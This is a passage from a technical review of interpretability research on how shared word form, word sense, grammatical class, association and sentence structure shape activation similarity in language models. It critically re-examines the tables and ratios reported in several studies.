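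In LLaMA-2-70B, the two mixed conditions differ by 0.041, and *R* is 0.45. If that ratio applies to the layer averages, the full range from "neither" to "both" is 0.041/0.45, or about 0.09. A shared word would then add about 0.066 and a shared sense about 0.025, so the shared word would account for roughly 73% of the range. These averages may not hold in every row and column of the table because of the possible interaction in this model.

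### Most of the decline comes early

Ait Hou and Hwa report *R* layer by layer for several models. Converted to shares of word form, their values are as follows.

| Model | First layer | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 87% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 65% |
| BERT | 83% | 74% | 68% | 61% | 60% |
| ELECTRA | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 77% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 96% | 63% | 74% | 67% | 63% |

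Only BERT comes close to a steady decline. LLaMA-2-13B reaches its final level a quarter of the way through its layers and then partly reverses. In ELECTRA, word form regains most of its early share by the last layer. This may be because ELECTRA is trained to detect words that another network has replaced, so the exact word stays relevant to the output.

In the replication on Wikipedia sentences, with 20 ambiguous nouns, shared words again had a larger effect than shared senses at every layer of GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B. For GPT-2, *R* runs from 0.98 to 0.57, which means word shares of 99% and 79%, compared with 87% and 65% in the first experiment. Ait Hou and Hwa describe GPT-2's values as closely matching the first experiment, but they match in direction more than in size. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the words and texts.

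Because *R* is a ratio, it also doesn't show how similar the activations are overall. All four average cosines are high in the early layers, fall to their lowest in the middle layers and partly recover near the end. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a similar pattern in the block outputs of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They studied words with unrelated senses, such as "bear", and words whose senses have drifted apart, such as "mouse". The activations for a word's two uses differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late layers, where the models' next-token predictions differed most. Scott and colleagues had kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, so the predictions were guaranteed to differ somewhat at the end.

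This can be reconciled with Ethayarajh's finding that uses of a word keep growing apart in GPT-2's upper layers. Scott and colleagues use raw cosines, which rise near the end of GPT-2 even for random words, so two uses of "bear" can become more similar while the gap between their similarity and that of random pairs shrinks. The common mean is probably not the whole explanation in newer models. Scott and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2025), who corrected for it and still found that Llama and Qwen models lose some of the separation between senses in late layers.

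### Clues that come after the word

Seven of Ait Hou and Hwa's nine models are GPT-type, so later words cannot affect the activation at the target word. In one of Scott and colleagues' example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", and it gives no clue to the sense. In another of their pairs, both sentences begin "I went to the bank for", but one ends in "money" and the other in "fishing", so the activations at "bank" in a GPT-type model are identical at every layer.

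SemCor sentences must often have the same problem. When the words that settle the sense come after the ambiguous word, the sense cannot affect the activation that Ait Hou and Hwa measure in a left-to-right model such as GPT-2. This lowers the estimated effect of meaning and raises the share of word form. It could also explain why word form has a lower share in the middle layers of BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions, than in those of GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute that difference to stronger separation of senses in such models, but it may simply arise because the models have access to more of the sentence. Repeating the analysis on sentences whose clue precedes the ambiguous word would show how much this matters.

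Synonyms raise another difficulty. Two occurrences of "bank" share their spelling completely, whereas "mistake" and "error" share their meaning only approximately and tend to occur in different phrases. The comparison therefore sets a full match in form against a partial match in meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa have a good reply in a second ratio that leaves out the synonyms:

$$\frac{s_{\text{word}}-s_{\text{neither}}}{s_{\text{both}}-s_{\text{neither}}}$$

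If the effects are additive, this is exactly the word share, *L*/(*L* + *S*). It uses all 407 words, and in the eight models tested it changed across the layers in the same way as *R*. Poor synonyms alone therefore do not produce the result.

The pairs with nothing in common may still be too dissimilar for a fair baseline. Ait Hou and Hwa draw them at random from unrelated words, and with 156 nouns and 251 verbs, nearly half of such draws would pair a noun with a verb. The other three conditions keep the part of speech constant. In the original ratio, this extra dissimilarity inflates the effects of word and sense equally, which pulls the word share towards one half and so works against their conclusion. In the ratio without synonyms, it inflates only the effect of the word.

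### The embedding baseline

Every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same embedding, so its later activations are bound to be somewhat similar. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect of word form does not come only from this shared embedding. To test this, they compare *R* computed from the embeddings with *R* in the MLP neurons. Their tables give these values, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Embedding | Layer 0 | A later layer |
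|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.629 (layer 1) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.700 (layer 1) |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.566 (layer 1) |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.528 (layer 1) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.516 (layer 5) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.406 (layer 5) |

*R* exceeds the embedding baseline only at layer 0, and only in GPT-type models. Ait Hou and Hwa list six of these models, and the margin is 0.015 to 0.031 in five of them and 0.096 in LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-2 is below its baseline from layer 1 onwards, and BERT and ELECTRA are below theirs at every layer. The tables therefore support a small amplification in the first layer of some models, followed by a decline.

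Even that amplification doesn't require new information about the word. Suppose "mistake" and "error" have similar embeddings. A nonlinear function can make its outputs for them less similar, while still giving identical outputs for two copies of "bank" with identical inputs. *R* then rises even though the network has used only the embeddings.

A value below the baseline does not prove inheritance either, because context could have replaced the embedding's contribution with another that has less effect. The comparison addresses a different question from the one Ait Hou and Hwa ask. They could address theirs by removing each word's embedding direction from the vectors that enter an MLP and measuring how similar the neurons remain.

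### Words that share only their first token

An activation can also get information about word identity from a neighbouring token. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama-2-7B. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, split each into two tokens, and built 6,254 pairs of words that share only the first token. For example, "folder" and "food" become "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od".

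In layer 1, the vectors that attention adds to the second tokens of two words had an average cosine similarity of 0.948 when the words had the same first token and 0.739 when they didn't. The effect is much clearer in three attention heads.

| Part of layer 1 attention | Same first token | Different first token |
|---|---|---|
| Full output | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
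| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

The output of head 27 is nearly the same for "folder" and "food", although the tokens at the positions that receive it are different. The high cosine similarity between unrelated words in the full output must come mainly from other heads. One possible source is the marker that begins every input, which all words can attend to.

Busigin and Pinter then copied activations between words to learn what this shared signal does. For each split word, they measured how close the second token's vector at layer 30 came to the vector of the same word left whole. They paired words that the model reassembled well with words that it reassembled badly, copied the attention output from the good word into the bad one, and checked whether the vector moved towards the good word. In pairs that share their last token, such as "poor" and "error", the copy closed 53% of the gap. In pairs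 that share their first token, it closed only 1%, since the two attention outputs were already almost the same. Copying the MLP output in those pairs closed 53% of the gap.

Attention thus adds information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second token into a representation specific to the word. "Folder" and "food" receive nearly the same addition from attention but still end up with different vectors. A shared feature can therefore make one component's output almost identical for two words without making their whole activations almost identical.

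The number of layers this takes varies with how a model encodes position. Among twelve models, those with rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into attention, completed most of the process in 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, including the GPT-2 family, took 5 to 10. The first layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 may therefore be at different stages of this process when a word has several tokens.

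Busigin and Pinter chose pairs with a large difference in success, presented the words without context, and split them artificially. Names and technical terms that a tokenizer always splits have no whole-word vector to compare with, and the same process may not apply to them.

### Neurons that respond to both senses

A population of neurons can have similar activations for two senses of a word because all the neurons are somewhat insensitive to the difference or because many are completely insensitive to it. To distinguish these cases, Ait Hou and Hwa score each neuron for each word. The score is the difference between the neuron's average activations in the two senses, divided by the standard deviation within senses. They call a neuron sense-selective if its score exceeds 2, and sense-blind if its score is below 0.5 and the neuron is reasonably active.

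Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective at any layer of the 12-layer models, and some of these may have appeared selective by chance. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons with no preference would score above 2 with five sentences per sense. With ten sentences per sense, about the average in the dataset, this falls to 0.03%.

Ait Hou and Hwa trained simple classifiers on each group's activations to distinguish the word senses. Accuracy was 91.1% with selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with blind neurons. The classifiers identified the word itself about 85% of the time with all three groups. Unless they selected the neurons on different sentences from those used for testing, the selection partly explains the differences in sense accuracy, since a neuron chosen because its activations differ between two sets of sentences will help to separate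 those sets.

In the Wikipedia data, a classifier using sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for one using selective neurons. How far 83.6% exceeds guessing depends on how common each sense is. Still, the result suggests that "blind" is too strong a word for these neurons, because many neurons with weak preferences can jointly represent a distinction that none of them shows clearly.

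Ablation tests whether the model uses the difference. For 53 words with two senses each, labeled A and B, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons per group with their averages and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text.

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
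| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result is clear only for sense B, because removing random neurons changed perplexity on the sense A sentences by an even larger amount, though in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific to one sense as ablating blind neurons, but this figure is the average of about 2.8 for sense A and 10.5 for sense B. The advantage also shrinks in larger models. Removing selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as removing other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

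### Twenty directions for word identity

If word form contributed to similarity through a few directions in activation space, researchers could remove those directions and compare meanings without the effect of form. Ait Hou and Hwa looked for such directions using 62 words that have synonyms. For each word, they subtracted its synonym's average activation from its own, which should cancel the meaning and leave the form. They then found the main directions among the 62 differences and removed them from the activations by projection.

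| Directions removed | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: *R* | Pythia-1B: gap | Pythia-1B: *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

The gap is the average cosine similarity of same-word pairs minus that of synonym pairs. Removing 20 directions shrinks it by 60% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. Ait Hou and Hwa write that the gap falls by 37 to 51%, but those percentages are for the fall in *R*.

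They also report that after this step same-word similarity in GPT-2 rose by 0.019 and synonym similarity fell by 0.054. These changes would widen the gap between the two to 0.192, but reversing both signs gives 0.046, almost exactly the reported value, so the signs are probably misprints. If so, about three quarters of the narrowing comes from synonyms becoming more alike, and the rest from different senses of a word becoming less alike.

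Removing the directions in which words differ from their synonyms should have this effect. Ait Hou and Hwa stress that 20 directions are less than 1% of the 3,072 in GPT-2's MLP. But 62 difference vectors can span at most 62 directions, and removing 50 of those must eliminate most of what distinguishes these words from their synonyms. If the test pairs use the same words, the reversal at 50 is almost inevitable. Finding the directions with one set of words and testing them on another would give stronger evidence for a general subspace of word identity.

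### Features of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Ait Hou and Hwa found that, depending on the layer, 18 to 32% of the features active for an ambiguous word in GPT-2 responded about equally to both senses, compared with 19 to 36% in Pythia-410M. Increasing the number of features in GPT-2 from about 32,000 to 128,000 made little difference.

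They interpret these features as representing word form, but responding to both senses of a word is not enough to show this. One of their own examples, feature 5132, responds equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that is active for so many words can hardly identify any of them. It may represent something that nearly half of all inputs have in common, and such a feature would respond equally to the senses of almost every word. The reported percentages therefore combine features specific to one word with general ones. For individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa do measure how specific a response is to one word. Applying that measure to autoencoder features would separate the two groups.

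*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-2. It used 1,112 pairs of contexts for the same word, half with the same sense and half with different senses. When the senses differed, the cosine distance was larger between the feature vectors than between the original activations. However, sparse vectors may be further apart for any two contexts, including two with the same sense, and this comparison doesn't control for that.

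Their main test does include both kinds of pair. It checks whether the single most active feature changes exactly when the sense changes. Accuracy improved with the number of features until there were about 64 times as many features as activation dimensions. Ait Hou and Hwa's two autoencoders have roughly 40 and 170 times as many, so most of the increase from one to the other lies beyond the point where Minegishi and colleagues stopped seeing gains. The other results are compatible too, since the strongest feature can distinguish two senses of "space" while a quarter of the remaining active features do not.

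Minegishi and colleagues also found that senses become easier to distinguish from around the sixth layer. They measured this only by how often different senses had different top features. They note that an autoencoder with random activations would get the highest possible score on this measure, so the improvement with depth could partly reflect top features changing more often between any two contexts.

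Shared word form also matters to the late-2026 debate over whether neurons mix unrelated jobs as much as researchers had believed. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Some neurons that appear to have two jobs may be responding to one word. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

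## Single words: grammatical class, individual identity and association

Two words that differ in spelling and meaning can still have similar activations, for example because both are nouns, both are common, or one is associated with the other, as "road" is with "car". Some of this similarity exists before the first layer, because training gives certain words similar embeddings.

### Embeddings during training

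Papadimitriou and Prince studied the embedding matrix at 153 training checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they correlated the distances between word embeddings with human similarity ratings, shared grammatical categories and differences in word frequency. They compared only the rank order of the coordinates in each pair of embeddings, so that a few large coordinates wouldn't dominate.

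The correlation with human ratings came close to its final value within 10,000 training steps (Pythia was trained for more than 140,000). Correlations with grammatical categories peaked about 15% of the way through Pythia's training and then settled slightly lower, but in OLMo the correlation with part of speech kept rising.

The ratings come in two sets, one for similarity ("car" and "truck") and one for relatedness ("car" and "road"). Pythia's final input embeddings correlated at 0.56 with the similarity ratings and 0.21 with the relatedness ratings. For GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, the figures are 0.59 and 0.50. Association therefore has little effect on similarity at Pythia's input. If it affects similarity in later activations, the layers have probably added most of that effect.

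Frequency had a slower effect, with words of similar frequency rank moving closer together throughout training. But the most common words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of", and Papadimitriou and Prince say they cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of function. Only the 100 most common words lost all trace of the random values their embeddings had before training, so two rarer words may be slightly similar by chance. Late in training, the pairs that converged most were rare nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos".

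Different models may start from similar arrangements of words. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues, who found that token embeddings in different language models have similar relative orientations.

### Word and class

Houghton and colleagues measured how much grammatical class adds to word identity after the embedding. They separated word, class and interaction effects, as in the earlier example of "walk" and "run".

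In the same example, subtracting the overall mean leaves 4 for "walk" as a noun, 0 for "walk" as a verb, and −2 for "run" as either. Multiplying each word's noun value by its verb value, as a measure of their similarity, gives 0 for "walk" and 4 for "run", an average of 2. This average equals the squared word effect minus the squared class effect and the squared interaction, 4 − 1 − 1. The last two are subtracted because, with two classes, the class effect and the interaction each have opposite signs in the noun and the verb.

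Let *A*, *B* and *G* be the shares of word, class and interaction, and *n* the number of words. With two classes, the average similarities are then

$$\text{same word, other class: } A-B-G \qquad \text{other word, same class: } B-\frac{A+G}{n-1}$$

Here similarity is the average dot product after mean subtraction, divided by the average squared length. This ratio is close to a cosine when the vectors have similar lengths.

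Houghton and colleagues used about 41,000 annotated English sentences. They selected 78 words that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They tested three sizes of Pythia and three of OPT-BabyLM, a family trained on about 100 million words of the kind available to children. The table gives the shares at the last layer of the largest models and the similarities that the formulas imply.

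| Model and contrast | Word | Class | Interaction | Same word, other class | Other word, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 1.3B, noun/verb | 0.843 | 0.049 | 0.108 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B, noun/verb | 0.670 | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| BabyLM 1.3B, subject/object | 0.894 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1.4B, subject/object | 0.828 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

Even at the last layer, sharing a word raises similarity far more than sharing a grammatical class does. Pythia has the larger interaction in both contrasts. It was trained on much more data than the other model family, but the two families also use different tokenizers, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

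These figures describe averages over many contexts. In single occurrences, context accounts for 56 to 72% of the variation. For nouns and verbs in Pythia-1.4B, the word accounts for 18.8%, its grammatical class for 2.4% and the interaction between the two for 6.8%. If the contexts were otherwise unrelated, two verb uses of "walk" would have a similarity of about 0.28, a noun use and a verb use of it about 0.10, and two different verbs about 0.02.

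### Changes with depth

At the embedding layer, the interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variation among the averages. "Walk" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb, so this small interaction presumably comes from details such as capital letters. The class effect and the interaction both grow with depth, so the word's share falls. By the last layer, the interaction reaches 10 to 25% for nouns and verbs and 5 to 9% for subjects and objects.

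Whether a word is a noun or a verb matters more in a model's output than in its last-layer activations. When Houghton and colleagues converted those activations into next-token scores, the class share for nouns and verbs rose in all six models, from 5–10% to 12–15%. This makes sense, since the words that tend to follow nouns differ from those that tend to follow verbs. The class share for subjects and objects showed no consistent change.

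*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found a similar trend in 25 models by training simple classifiers to identify a word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense) from its activation. In English, accuracy for the base form started at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, while accuracy for inflection stayed near 90 to 100%. A classifier can use a difference that has little effect on cosine similarity, so high accuracy for inflection doesn't mean that inflection makes activations much more similar.

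Li and Subramani also gave every word form a random label and trained classifiers to predict it. These classifiers did about as well as the ones trained to predict base forms, which suggests that the base-form classifiers mostly recognized individual word forms. The base form was harder to identify from attention outputs, with roughly 20 to 40% accuracy in the middle layers, compared with 60 to 90% from the block outputs. Much of the word information in the block outputs may therefore have been there since the earliest layers.

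### Rescaling and overlapping directions

Before splitting the activations, Houghton and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation to limit the influence of outlier dimensions. In Pythia-1.4B, this hardly changed the interaction's share of the noun/verb variation, which was 0.238 without rescaling and 0.242 with it. The class share fell from 0.124 to 0.086, apparently because some of Pythia's high-variance coordinates differ between nouns and verbs. In the BabyLM models, rescaling made almost no difference.

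Houghton and colleagues also measured how much the components overlap in direction. At the last layer, only 0.3 to 0.7% of the word effects' squared length lies along the class direction, so removing that direction from the activations would leave the differences between words almost intact. The interaction overlaps more with the other components. 11 to 24% of its squared length lies within the word and class directions for nouns and verbs, and 7 to 18% for subjects and objects.

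All these overlaps are 3.5 to 13 times those of random directions. From the smallest to the largest BabyLM model, the overlap between word and class for nouns and verbs fell from 0.0052 to 0.0035, but its ratio to chance rose from 4.2 to 7.6 because chance overlap falls faster as width increases. Houghton and colleagues' conclusion that the components become less orthogonal as models get wider therefore holds only relative to chance. Random directions are also an easy baseline to exceed. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even unrelated components are likely to share the directions with the most variation.

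### Sources of the interaction

A neuron can produce an interaction between word and grammatical class even if it receives no input specific to "walk" as a verb. Suppose it receives +1 for "walk" and −1 for "run", and +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. Its total inputs are 2 for "walk" as a noun, 0 for "walk" as a verb, 0 for "run" as a noun and −2 for "run" as a verb. If the neuron replaces negative numbers with 0, its outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Word, class and their interaction each account for a third of the variation in these outputs, although the inputs had no interaction.

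To see how large this effect might be, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. Each language had 60 word forms, 4 classes and 400 contexts. A formula with adjustable weights for word, class, interaction and context set the next-token probabilities. The networks had one hidden layer, with or without a nonlinear function. Across 37,800 runs, they varied the formula's weights, the width of the hidden layer and the number of directions in the interaction.

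When the language had no interaction, nonlinear networks still developed a detectable one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This interaction was tiny, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks, far below the 0.10 to 0.25 for nouns and verbs in the language models. Nonlinearity in a single layer is too weak to explain those larger shares, but transformers apply nonlinear functions in every layer, and the effect could accumulate.

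Meaning is another likely source of interaction. The noun "park" usually refers to a green space, and the verb to leaving a car somewhere. A reliable difference between these uses would count as an interaction, even if it concerns word sense rather than grammar.

The preceding context could also produce the interaction. Houghton and colleagues predicted each word's activation from the previous word's, using a linear map fitted on other words. This explained only 8 to 21% of the interaction at the last layer, and a nonlinear map did no better. However, attention at "walk" can collect information from earlier words that is missing from the previous word's activation, so the remaining 79 to 92% may still come from context.

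In a last test, Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction and trained a classifier to distinguish the two uses of each word. In the largest models, accuracy was 90 to 94% for nouns and verbs and 80 to 84% for subjects and objects, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this as evidence that the interaction contains class information. But with two classes, any nonzero interaction differs between a word's two uses by definition. The accuracies do show that the difference is large enough to recognize in single occurrences.

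### Forced choices and free associations

*From Associations to Activations* covers 5,000 common English nouns, so grammatical class is nearly constant. It tests whether nouns that a model treats as related in its answers also have similar activations. It uses eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4.

The researchers collected the answers in two ways. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun with up to 16 candidates and picked the two most similar or most closely related to it. Comparing the noun with every other noun once took 313 rounds. In the free-association task, the model produced five words in response to a noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. For each task, two nouns count as similar if they elicited similar sets of answers, after reweighting to reduce the influence of very common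 answers.

The researchers also recorded each noun's activation in four contexts. The first was a set of 50 web sentences, over which they averaged the activation. The other three were single prompts containing the noun: the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the mean activation, computed cosines between nouns and correlated these with the similarities from the models' answers. They did the same with three other tables of word similarity. The first is based on FastText's fixed word vectors, which were learned from web text. The second is based on BERT's vector for each noun after "This is a". The third, the cross-model consensus, is the average activation similarity in the seven other models, over all their layers.

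| Predictor | Averaged over sentences | Single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.346 | 0.432–0.463 |
| Free association | 0.140 | 0.178–0.199 |
| FastText | 0.153 | 0.207–0.215 |
| BERT | 0.081 | 0.115–0.117 |
| Cross-model consensus | 0.573 | 0.792–0.802 |

These correlations are averages over models and layers. Word frequency alone cannot explain the forced-choice result. When the researchers compared nouns only within the same third of the frequency range, the correlations were still 0.37 for the rarest third, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most common third.

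Free association matches activations almost as well as forced choice among a noun's closest neighbours, though its correlation over all pairs is much weaker. Among each noun's five nearest neighbours, activations shared 19.7% with forced choice and 18.1% with free association, where chance is 0.1%. As the neighbourhood grew to 200 nouns, the overlap with forced choice rose to 28.5%, while the overlap with free association never exceeded 18.1%. Free association seems to identify a noun's closest neighbours well but provide little information about the rest. Most pairs of nouns have almost no answers in common, so the task cannot rank them. Forced choice compares every pair, which gives it an advantage when the correlation covers all pairs.

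### The layers of strongest agreement

The layer at which activations best match a predictor depends on the context. In single prompts, nearest-neighbour overlap typically peaked around layers 8 to 12 in models with 28 to 42 layers. When activations were averaged over sentences, it peaked around layer 23 for forced choice and layer 24 for FastText.

One possible reason is that when a single prompt is used, every noun follows the same words, so in these left-to-right models any difference between two activations must come from the nouns themselves. In web sentences, the preceding words differ too, and an average over 50 sentences includes information about the topics and phrases that usually come before the noun. Later layers may have gathered more of this information.

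The cross-model consensus had its highest correlation at layer 33, but only four of the eight models have that many layers. If the researchers averaged the models by layer number, the peak may partly reflect which models are deep enough to be included.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, also found that context changes the apparent location of information. They used activations from ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. In activations averaged over sentences, accuracy peaked in earlier layers for frequency than for concreteness and emotional tone. The order was similar across models, and the last layer was not the best for any property. But with words in context, accuracy stayed at 80 to 90% of its maximum over much of the network, so small differences between peak layers mean little.

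### Correlated predictors

The five similarity tables for nouns overlap heavily in what they measure. To test what the models' answers add, *From Associations to Activations* fitted a regression on pairs from 4,000 nouns and predicted activation similarity for pairs from the other 1,000. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. All five predictors together explained 58.7%. Forced choice added much more in some cases, up to 15.9 points for Gemma-2-9B with averaged sentences.

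A small gain does not mean that a predictor is unimportant. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) gives the standard way to divide explained variance between two predictors *a* and *b*:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}(a)}=R^2_{a,b}-R^2_b \qquad R^2_{\text{shared}}=R^2_a+R^2_b-R^2_{a,b}$$

For example, suppose that *a* and *b* correlate with activation similarity at 0.6 and 0.5, and with each other at 0.8. Alone, *a* explains 36% of the variance and *b* explains 25%. Together they explain 36.1%, made up of 11.1% unique to *a*, 0.1% unique to *b* and 24.9% shared. These numbers don't determine which predictor is responsible for the shared part. If *a* were a precise measurement of a feature and *b* a noisy measurement of the same feature, *b* would add almost nothing, even though the feature mattered a great deal.

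This could easily apply here, because the consensus averages about 250 layers from seven models, which removes much of the noise, while free association data are sparse. The consensus is also not an input feature. It shows that the same pairs of nouns have similar activations across models, but the reason could be meaning, frequency, association or anything else that affects all the models. Forced choices have a related limitation. The model's own activations produce them, and the instructions ask for words that are "similar or closely related", which combines two possible causes of similar activations.

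Unique shares can also be too large. Suppose *a* correlates with the outcome at 0.5, *b* does not correlate with the outcome, and *a* and *b* correlate at 0.6. Then *a* alone explains 25% and both together explain 39%, so *b*'s unique share is 14%, although *b* helps only by cancelling a part of *a* that is unrelated to the outcome. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns of this effect, known as suppression, in regressions on similarity tables.

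Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, used simulations to show that correlated features can lead both RSA and regression to the wrong conclusion. They generated responses from 20 features, then compared the true set with a rival set with five features replaced. When the responses were a weighted sum of ten features, RSA chose the true set in 91.6% of simulations. Raising the correlation among the ten irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced this to 76.1%, while regression stayed at about 94%. When the responses depended on the similarities among the inputs instead, regression's accuracy fell more, from 97.1% to 80.9%, while RSA's fell from 99.0% to 95.4%.

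Choosing better words would help more than changing the statistic. Papadimitriou and Prince used two sets of ratings that partly separate similarity from relatedness, but they applied them only to the embeddings. Researchers could apply them at every layer. If association becomes more important with depth, the correlation between activations and relatedness ratings should rise from 0.21, its value at Pythia's embeddings.

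## Sentences with the same grammatical structure or the same meaning

Some features belong to a whole sentence rather than to a single word. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same grammatical structure, while "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" have nearly the same meaning. Acevedo and colleagues used these examples in a 2026 study that measured how both kinds of match affect the similarity of activations at each layer. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3 and repeated their tests on two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

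### Building the sentence pairs

The study defines a sentence's structure as its part-of-speech template, the sequence of its word classes. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 250 templates of statements with 6 to 10 words, then for up to 100 sentences per template, though it usually produced far fewer. They discarded templates that had fewer than five sentences or whose sentences sounded unnatural. This left 2,098 sentences in 96 templates, or about 22 per template.

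Gemini and ChatGPT then wrote a "syntax twin" for each sentence, with the same template but an unrelated meaning. The average word overlap between a sentence and its twin is only 0.1.

To get pairs of sentences with the same meaning, the researchers had ChatGPT write a loose paraphrase of each original with a different structure. They kept the roughly 2,000 pairs with a word overlap below 0.65. They also had language models translate every original into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and fluent speakers checked at least 50 random translations in each language.

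| Sentence | Relation to the original |
|---|---|
| We must carefully observe the rules | Original |
| We can barely see the stars | Syntax twin |
| You could neatly arrange the items | Another sentence with the same template |
| The rules must be followed with care | Paraphrase |
| Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas | Spanish translation |

The template here is pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. Sentences with the same template can have different grammatical structures. For example, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same template as "I liked the twist in the plot", but "with a spoon" modifies "ate", while "in the plot" modifies "the twist". Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of every template by hand and found that sentences with the same template tended to share a single structure.

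### Two centroids for one sentence

Let **X** be the activation of "We must carefully observe the rules" at some layer. The syntactic centroid **S** is the average activation of the *n* twins with the same template, and the semantic centroid **T** is the average activation of the six translations:

$$\mathbf{S}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\mathbf{s}_a \qquad\qquad \mathbf{T}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{g=1}^{6}\mathbf{t}_g$$

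The twins are about stars, items, tasks and newcomers, so their meanings should largely cancel in **S**. The translations differ in vocabulary and grammar, so these should largely cancel in **T**. The researchers remove structure from **X** by subtracting the component of **X** along **S**, using the earlier formula for projection removal. They remove meaning by subtracting the component along **T**. When they remove structure from the twins, they use centroids of the original sentences.

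In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) averaged GPT-2 activations over sentences with the same syntax to separate structure from meaning in the brain responses of 345 people who listened to stories. For each sentence in the stories, they built ten others by replacing every word with one of the same word class and grammatical function. They then corrected the grammar automatically and kept the sentences whose structure had changed least.

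Their reasoning also applies to the newer study. Each activation is the sum of a structural part that the sentences share and a part **z** that is specific to the sentence. If the **z** parts are independent and average to zero, the squared length of their mean over *n* sentences is 1/*n* of the usual squared length of **z**. That is 10% for ten sentences, 20% for the smallest templates of Acevedo and colleagues, and about 5% for a template of average size.

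Caucheteux and colleagues also checked that averaging had removed meaning. Linear models could predict a word's part of speech and its depth in the grammatical tree from the averaged activations, but not its frequency, its word embedding or its semantic category. They could predict all five from the original activations.

### A similarity score based on ranks

Acevedo and colleagues compare two collections of activations, such as those of the originals (*A*) and those of their twins (*B*). Within each collection, they rank all other sentences by their distance from sentence *i*. If sentence *j* is the closest to *i* among the originals, then $r^A_{ij}=1$. They then look up the rank of *j*'s twin among the neighbours of *i*'s twin, and repeat the procedure in the other direction. With *N* sentences in each collection, the score is

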